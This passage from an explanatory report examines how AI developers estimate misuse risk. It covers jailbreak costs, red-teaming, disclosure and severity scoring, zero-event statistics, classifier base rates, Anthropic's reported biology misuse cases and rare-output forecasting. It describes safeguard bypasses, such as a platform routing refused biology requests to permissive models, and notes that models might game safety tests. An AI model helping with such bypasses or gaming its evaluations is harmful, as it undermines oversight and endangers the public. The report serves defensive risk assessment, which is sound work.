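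Attackers also learn from failure. In Anthropic's public challenge, the successful testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question alone. Their fortieth attempt was much more dangerous than their first, so multiplying the average success rate by the number of attempts would misestimate the risk.

Attackers can also share jailbreaks that work. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 and 500 people use it, that is $28 each. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak becoming public while several people are partway through planning an attack. In the simulation, all of them make progress from that day as if the safeguards were gone. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly it can respond as well as how hard the jailbreak was to find. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a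 fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

A given cost protects against some attackers more than others. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000, so spending $14,000 would take about half of everything they have. A ransomware gang that expects to collect millions would treat the same amount as a business expense. Red teams can't measure how many such attackers exist or how much time and money they would spend, and both would be needed to turn the cost into a probability.

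Comparisons are more reliable than the absolute figures. When Timm and colleagues calculated the costs in other ways, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not. A developer that wants to loosen a classifier can run the same attacks and requests before and after the change. If the cost of a universal jailbreak drops from over $14,000 to $300, the developer learns that the change made the classifier much easier to defeat, even if it doesn't know the probability of an attack. It should also test domains that it did not mean to change. Grok 4.3 had ten biology jailbreaks and Grok 4.5 had none, but in each of the other domains Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

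### What outside testers get to see

Outsiders have less reason than the developer's own staff to hope the safeguards pass, but they are usually limited to the access and time the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the 2025 challenge, the people who succeeded took 50 hours on average, which is more than one person works in an ordinary week. AISI's two-day test of Fable 5 had the same limitation.

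Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers send requests to the model and read its answers, with very little technical information. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they can examine the whole model, retrain it, and read comprehensive documentation. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on tests of what a model can do, where limited access leads testers to miss dangerous abilities. Access also matters when testing safeguards, because a tester who sees only a refusal may not know which safeguard produced it. If testers know which classifiers are running and what each is meant to catch, they can look for gaps between them.

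Developers can reasonably object to giving testers full access, because a tester who knows exactly how the classifiers work could leak something that helps attackers. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage this risk with temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and supervised reading rooms. Those measures take staff time, and a longer test can delay a release. Basic access may be enough for a minor update, but it is much harder to defend when the test is meant to justify giving the public a capability that the developer itself considers dangerous.

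The developer's interest also affects the test in less visible ways, because the developer chooses the testers, writes the forbidden requests, sets the reward and usually decides what to publish. Anthropic's 2025 bounties for universal jailbreaks ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. The company calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. At the bottom of the range, the same work would pay $30 an hour, which might attract few skilled people and so produce a reassuring result.

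### Reporting a jailbreak

People outside these programmes find jailbreaks too, and the developer can fix only the ones it hears about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's non-disclosure terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

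Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. But a permanent ban on disclosure stops a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness, and it lets the developer report only its successes. Anthropic showed that it doesn't need such strict terms when it opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, which may put off the people with the most valuable findings.

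Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Eventually they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work in computer security since 1988, receiving reports of software flaws and coordinating the repairs. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, although developers can still ignore them. Gleave's organisation might gain work from a clearinghouse, so he has an interest in the proposal, but readers can easily check the gaps he and Barton-Cooper describe against the companies'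 own rules.

FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. According to Gleave, the developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Software companies have long had a common scale for the severity of security flaws. In 2026 nothing comparable had general acceptance for jailbreaks, although the bounty operator 0DIN had proposed a score of its own in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*. The draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes:

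- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
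- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack of the kind found in tutorials is CJS-0.

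Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a way to make Fable 5 write exploits for one type of flaw in file-transfer software, and reports it privately. The exploits are as good as a specialist's, so capability gain scores 4. The technique works on several products but only one type of flaw, so a scorer might give it 1 for breadth. It needs skilled prompting and many retries, so it might get 1 for ease of weaponisation. Discoverability scores 0. The total of 6 puts the finding between informational and critical, which only the highest totals reach. If one of the exploits used an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of hospitals run, the scorers could raise the level even though the technique is narrow.

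A finding's score can change even if the model doesn't. If somebody posts the technique online, discoverability rises from 0 to the maximum. If another scorer shows that a free model writes the same exploits, capability gain falls to 0 and the finding becomes CJS-0, whatever its other scores. This makes the comparison with other models the most important judgement on the scale.

A jailbreak can score 0 for discoverability because a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also gives the developer an incentive to keep the researcher quiet, since that keeps the jailbreak's rating down.

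The draft also names nobody to settle disagreements. Developers and researchers already disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the model had merely kept responding despite its own refusals, and that the separate classifiers against the worst misuse still worked. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own product. The rule against lowering the provisional level limits a developer's discretion only after someone has chosen the four scores.

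The scale covers only cybersecurity, and some of the companies drafting it develop models it would be used to judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless welcomed it a month later and asked other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They suggested that developers that grade their own reports let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics.

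Amazon's finding shows why an appeal would matter. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, the same level as the tutorial example. Yet the government had treated it as grounds for shutting down the model. The draft scale would have given both sides clearer terms for their disagreement, but there would still have been nobody to decide which side was right.

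## What follows when no severe misuse has been seen?

Red-teaming and severity scores concern what an attacker could do. A developer that wants to lift a restriction can also point out that there has been no known severe misuse. This argument carries some weight, because a model that often helped people cause disasters would leave traces. Its strength depends on how many chances there were for a disaster and whether anyone would have noticed one.

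### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with new operations. Some were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole surgery. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a series of operations can still happen. By the simple formula they recommended, if an event has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30.

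This *rule of three* assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of producing the event. The chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely, so the limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record has only a 5% chance: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

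*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical decision much like restoring a capability. A hospital that is short of monitored beds starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds, and none of the first 100 is harmed. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%.

Suppose a developer reviews ten million conversations with a model and finds no severe misuse. The upper limit on the rate is then three events per ten million conversations. If people hold a billion conversations with the model each year, that limit allows up to 300 events a year. To lower it to one event a year, the developer would need three billion conversations without severe misuse, which would take three years.

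The figure of 300 is a ceiling, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far such a ceiling can exceed a sensible estimate. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. The paper then adds a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the data were collected. With a prior that treats the new agent as probably about as risky as the old one, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

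Their example also shows how much the answer depends on the prior when there are no events to count. With 167 clean cases, several standard priors meant to express ignorance give limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A radiologist can at least start from the old agent's record, but a developer restoring a dangerous capability has no older product with a known rate of disasters.

### Why misuse breaks the rule

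Most of those ten million conversations are about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, and they do not test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Suppose only five came from people who were seriously trying, and all five failed. The exact calculation (the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers) then gives an upper limit of 45% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. If nobody tried, the record provides no information about how an attempt would end. The limit of 300 events a year still holds if next year's users are like last year's, but it fails if a few determined groups arrive.

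The rule also holds only if the probability of the event stays constant. A patient is no more likely to react to a contrast agent because the previous 167 did not, but misuse can become more likely over time because attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the clean record before then comes from a period when attackers didn't have it.

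Restoring a capability also changes the probability of severe harm. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 requests that would lead to severe harm. A clean record with the classifier running puts an upper bound on the rate of harm that gets past it, but the rate without the classifier could be a hundred times higher. By the same arithmetic as before, ten million clean conversations would then be consistent with up to 30,000 events a year, which is too many for the record to be a useful bound. OpenAI had this problem in 2019, when it was about to release a larger version of GPT-2 and its clean record came from smaller ones.

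Even a record from the right period is only as reliable as the developer's ability to detect misuse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess medical treatments, recommends asking of any claim of zero events how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a developer would notice only one severe misuse in ten, the limit rises from 300 events a year to 3,000. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that nobody has burgled them, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

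Developers often have something closer to the 10%. They cannot read the conversations of customers who have a no-retention agreement. An attacker may get one useful answer from a model, do everything else with other tools, and never appear in the developer's records again. The follow-up period can also be too short, since a group that gets help designing a pathogen may then need a year or more in the laboratory.

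Counting reports from outsiders does not solve this. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports people happen to send in. The regulators prefer the rule of three, even though it can make a side effect look more common than it is. A developer that learns of misuse mainly from journalists, victims and the police has the same kind of data, but lacks the clinical trials that drug companies can use instead.

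### One real case in a thousand flags

Developers can search their own traffic instead of waiting for reports, but rare misuse is hard to find even with a very good classifier. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. *Bayes' rule* gives the probability that a flagged request is malicious. It divides the share of all requests that are malicious and flagged by the share that are flagged for any reason:

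(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099

In a billion requests, the classifier flags 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

If a human reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing a million flags would take around 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people. A large developer could afford that. But each reviewer would see about a thousand false alarms for every real case, which would come up about once every two working weeks, and might well dismiss the real case as another false alarm.

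Reviewers miss some malicious requests and flag some harmless ones. Suppose they recognise 80% of the malicious requests and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. They will report about 20,800 suspicious requests, of which 792 are malicious. With no malicious requests at all, they would still report 20,000. A published total of suspected misuse can therefore be nearly the same whether a thousand attackers used the model or none did. A small change in how strict the reviewers are would change the total more than removing every attacker would.

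More layers of review help. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system in which filters block a suspicious answer, an automated review follows, and people look at the case when needed. If the automated review removed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 99% of the real cases, about one in eleven of the remaining flags would be real. That works only if the two layers make different mistakes. Both may flag a virologist's question about a dangerous outbreak strain as weapons work.

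The calculation also depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is hard to measure when false positives are rare. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and all 13,000 babies screened before her had tested negative. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If its false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three limit, her chance of having it was 1.7%. Her father and his colleagues estimated 5.3%, using a prior informed by the researchers who had developed the test. Follow-up tests showed she was healthy.

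Winkler and colleagues use Casey's case to warn against choosing the most cautious-looking number at every step. Using the upper limit on the test's error rate seems cautious, but it makes the illness look less likely. A developer that assumes a high rate of false alarms to be fair to its users will likewise conclude that almost any flagged account is innocent, even the rare one that is guilty. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the best available estimate together with the full range of uncertainty.

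### What past attacks can tell us

If the developer's own records contain no disasters, past attacks by terrorists, cults and lone criminals are another source of evidence about the risk of severe misuse. An estimate based on them depends on the *reference class*, the group of past cases that someone treats as comparable.

The best-known cases vary widely. In September 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and trained scientists, tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known casualties. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five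 people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them.

No biological attack by a non-state group has killed a thousand or more people in the past 50 years. By the rule of three, the risk of such an attack could still be as high as 6% a year. If the count also includes biological and chemical attacks that made hundreds of people ill, there have been at least two since 1984, a rate of at least 5% a year, but for far less serious events. Someone else may argue that only the years since AI models could give expert-level help are comparable. If that means three years, the absence of attacks is compatible with an annual risk of up to 63%.

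Including hoaxes, failed plots and the poisoning of single victims makes a list of known attacks much longer, but most of the additions have little in common with an attempt to start an epidemic. The list still omits attempts that failed and were never discovered.

The reasons for past failures matter more than the totals. Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax failed partly because the cult grew a strain used in animal vaccines, and its sarin was impure and crudely dispersed. A model that could spot such mistakes might have made the cult far more dangerous, in which case the historical record understates the risk after restoration. But the record is a better guide if groups usually fail at the practical laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI made no clear difference to novices doing such work. The army scientist already had the skills and materials that most groups lack, so a model would probably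 have added little for him. We can't tell from history which of these cases future attackers will resemble, which is one reason analysts also use expert forecasts and explicit models of each step.

### Five biology cases

Developers can also get evidence from users whose actions could precede an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases among the misuse it covers from December 2025 to August 2026. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons.

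The first case began in May, when Claude's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They described the work as civilian research, but it was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator was back within days and changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

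In another case, a researcher spent several weeks studying how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals, over thousands of messages. The classifiers on stronger models limited the user to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

The classifiers interfered much less in the remaining cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade the immune system. One researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. In the venom and toxin cases, Claude helped with most of the work before Anthropic banned the accounts, although some headlines said that Anthropic had blocked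 these efforts.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Work on how a virus spreads or evades immunity can lead to better vaccines as well as more dangerous viruses, and the grant on orthopoxviruses focused on weakening the virus. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, pointed out that people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

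Anthropic's suspicion therefore relied partly on context, such as the military institute, the vague progress reports and the users' attempts to hide their location. Hiding their location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because Anthropic doesn't serve their countries and a scientist there who only wants to cure a disease would also have to hide it to use Claude. Indeed, when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

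The press reaction was mixed. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggested that these cases might be the most worrying in the report, but noted that Anthropic had not named the researchers or institutions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* stressed that the company had found no concrete instance of a scientist using Claude for an openly harmful purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* complained that AI companies constantly find ways to announce how clever their products are, but called reports like this one useful. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

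Anthropic had good reason to withhold the names, since the scientists may be innocent and exposure could endanger them. But without the names, outsiders can't check its judgement of the cases, and the company concludes from them that advanced biology should be available only through trusted-access programmes, which it would run. Its claim about the danger is fairly modest, since it presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers often get around its controls to do dual-use work, not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

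### How near misses inform and mislead

A *precursor* is an event that has to come before a disaster, such as a group asking for help to make a virus more transmissible. A *near miss* is an event that would have led to disaster if one more barrier had failed. Both are more common than disasters, so analysts can count them even when no disaster has occurred.

Suppose a developer finds 20 projects a year that use its model for potentially dangerous virus research. If one in ten has a harmful purpose, one in ten of those gets decisive help from the model, and one in 20 of those ends in a successful attack, the expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. Only the 20 comes from observation. If each of the other three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer ranges from one attack in 2,700 years to one in less than four years.

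Precursors are more useful for showing changes in risk. If the number of such projects doubles in a year, the risk has probably grown, even if nobody knows its absolute level. But the count would also double if the developer became twice as good at finding them. Anthropic describes its five cases as the most notable it has found, not typical ones, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Its investigators also followed signs such as proxies and reseller accounts, which would lead them to scientists in blocked countries more readily than to a lone attacker with an ordinary account in the United States.

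What prevented the harm also matters. In the bird-flu case, a safeguard kept the researcher on weak models, which suggests that the restriction worked. In the chikungunya case, the safeguard worked on Claude, but the platform's operator found other models to answer the requests. If the venom researcher was looking for painkillers, there was no near miss. It would be misleading to count all five cases as averted disasters, or to dismiss them because nobody died.

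The evidence on cyber misuse is much firmer. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, enough to compare techniques and follow trends. The September report also describes attacks that did real damage. Criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. None of this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a developer that calls its cyber record clean is relying on that very high threshold.

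### Two readings of a clean record

Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models in the period, while criminals and spies used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger safeguards on Fable 5 may be working. It is also possible that few attackers are interested in the model and that the safeguards are stricter than they need to be.

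We cannot tell from the comparison which of these readings is correct. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months in the report, because of its late release and the suspension. Attackers who already had a working method on Opus had little reason to switch. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, which were unlikely to include criminals.

A clean record is likely whether the restriction is working or was never needed. Suppose that without the restriction there would be an average of one severe event a year, and that the restriction prevents nine out of ten. A year under the restriction then has about a 90% chance of passing without an event. If there was never any danger, the chance is 100%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after a clean year, raise the probability that the restriction is unnecessary from 50% to only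 about 52.5%.

A clean year without the restriction would be much more informative. It would have only a 37% chance of happening if the danger were real, so the same person would become about 73% confident that the danger isn't real. But if the danger is real, running that test has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. If the danger is only one event a century, the test is much safer but provides very little evidence.

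In June 2025, when OpenAI was preparing for models that could help novices make biological weapons, it wrote that it was not acceptable to wait and see whether a biological event occurred before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people might make such weapons.

OpenAI is right about biology, where one event could kill thousands of people. But its position alone could justify keeping any restriction forever, because people could conclude from an attack that the restriction was needed and from the absence of one that it was working. A developer can avoid this problem only by looking for evidence that would differ depending on whether the restriction is needed.

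The developer could begin by measuring how much misuse it would notice. Red-teamers could pose as attackers through ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. Finding no real attackers is meaningful evidence that there are few if the staff catch 45 out of 50 red-teamers, but not if they catch only five. Even a high catch rate may apply only to attackers who behave like the red-teamers.

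The developer could also investigate a sample of the requests it blocks. If nearly all of them come from patients, students and working scientists, the restriction is probably too broad. If some users respond by opening new accounts, disguising the same request or moving to weaker models, the restriction is affecting the people it should. The sample has to be large, because if one blocked request in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none.

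If someone else publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities, the developer gets a comparison it would never create itself. Several years without harm from that model would suggest that the restriction on the closed one prevents little. However, nobody can monitor private copies, so the developer would only learn of harm that becomes public. In cybersecurity, criminals' use of a new tool often shows up within months in the attacks that companies investigate. A biological project could remain hidden for years, so a restriction in biology may stay in place through several generations of models before this comparison provides much evidence about it.

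## How is the risk of an event that has never happened estimated?

A developer that can't wait years for such a comparison has to estimate the risk from its parts. Analysts usually break the feared event into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Some of the steps happen often enough to measure, even though the whole sequence has never happened.

### Multiplying the steps

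Suppose a developer wants to know how many deaths a restored biology capability would add. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts at an attack each year | 5 |
| Share of attempts that use the model | 0.4 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.05 |
| Added chance of success with the model's help | 0.01 |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 10,000 |

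The product is 5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. The first four factors multiply to 0.001, which means one extra successful attack every thousand years on average. That attack would kill 10,000 people, and in almost every year nobody would die.

Each factor has to describe the cases that remain after the earlier steps. For instance, the added chance of success must be estimated for people who got past the safeguards, who are probably more skilled than the average attacker. Suppose that two attempts a year use the model, one by a novice and one by a skilled group. The novice has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model's help would raise their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. For the skilled group, the figures are 9% and 1.9 points. The averages are still 5% and 1 point, but the expected toll is about 17 deaths a year instead of 10, because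 the group more likely to get past the safeguards also gains more from the model's help.

The inputs are also uncertain. The next table shows expected deaths a year if the chance of getting past the safeguards and the added chance of success could each be ten times lower or higher than the best guess.

| Chance of getting past the safeguards | Added success 0.1% | Added success 1% | Added success 10% |
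|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The answer now ranges from one death in ten years to 1,000 deaths a year. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 10 deaths a year but the mean is about 137, and the worst combination accounts for four fifths of the mean. Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 deaths a year, and the mean is almost 14 times that.

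The death toll has the same problem. An average of about 10,000 deaths could mean that 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill 100 people each and the other one starts an epidemic that kills a million. If only one successful attack in 1,000 starts such an epidemic, the average drops to about 1,100, although the typical attack still kills 100 people. The estimate depends heavily on the probability of the worst outcome, which is what experts know least about.

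A developer that wants to loosen a classifier needs to compare the product of these factors before and after the change. If the change raises the chance of getting past the safeguards from 5% to 20%, expected deaths rise from 10 to 40 a year. The increase is fourfold whatever the other factors are, as long as the change doesn't affect them. It might affect the number of attackers, because a model with a reputation for being helpful could attract more of them.

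### Forecasting outputs too rare to test

Developers can measure the chance that someone gets past the safeguards more directly than they can measure the other factors, but even this is hard when failures are rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical model where one in every hundred million prompts is likely to make it comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts from real users would include about a hundred.

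An older solution is *importance sampling*, in which testers make the rare event common and then correct the estimate to compensate. Suppose a strange phrase appears in one prompt in a million and makes the model misbehave half the time. Testers could put the phrase in one prompt in ten and count each failure as only 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 prompts they would see about 50 failures, which gives the right rate of one in two million. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It did better than ordinary random sampling, but it requires testers to find inputs that cause the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reported in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest outputs, the method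 often found no such inputs and so gave an estimate of zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's answers. They alter a model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight those answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. They also show that one answer per request is not enough to measure the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for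 one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They start with each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful output. If the model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and gives the harmful output once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, though testers who ask only once will probably see a refusal.

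They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores will roughly follow a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the line to the ten points. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be close to the one that only one query in *n* exceeds. Setting S to 1/*n* and solving gives the forecast:

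ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The last step converts the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives *a* = −4.6 and *b* = −13.8. On this line, the riskiest query in the test has about a 1% chance of producing the harmful output. The forecast is about 19% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries and 37% for the riskiest of a million.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecast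 was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across as many as 500,000 queries. That chance can be high even when each query looks fairly safe, because small risks add up over many queries.

These tests were easier than a real deployment. Most of them measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is weak evidence of whether the model would help someone through a whole project. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries used to make the forecast, and nobody changed tactics after a refusal.

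Schwarzer and Niekum found the method much less reliable on prompts from real users. They used prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of conversations to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. A jailbreak that someone invents after release breaks the second condition, because no test query resembles it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the errors in their experiments, but they tried it only on models far smaller than the leading ones, and they warn that a model might learn to score better without becoming safer.

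OpenAI uses a different method for more common failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took old ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared their predictions with the real rates, and most were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 answers, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

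Predictions like these are valuable because they can be publicly shown to be wrong. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. A sample of 100,000 conversations is too small to distinguish a failure that happens once in ten million answers from one that never happens. Williams and colleagues also left out groups that could easily include an attacker: business customers, developers who connect to the model through their own software, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

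All of these methods estimate only how a model behaves on certain inputs. Estimating the risk of an attack also requires knowing how many people want to make a weapon, which inputs they would choose, and whether they could carry out the instructions. Without that information, a developer that forecasts a one-in-a-million rate of harmful answers can't tell whether to expect no attacks or several.

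### From hours of red-teaming to expected deaths

Red-teaming measures effort in hours, but the chain requires a probability. Clymer and colleagues, whose red-teaming exercise for an imaginary developer was described earlier, connect the two with an *uplift model*. They assume that safeguards make attacks take longer and that many attackers will give up before they succeed.

The developer needs estimates of the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful attack (*D*), how long attackers keep trying, and their chance of success after a given time. The yearly risk is

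R = *a* × *D* × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

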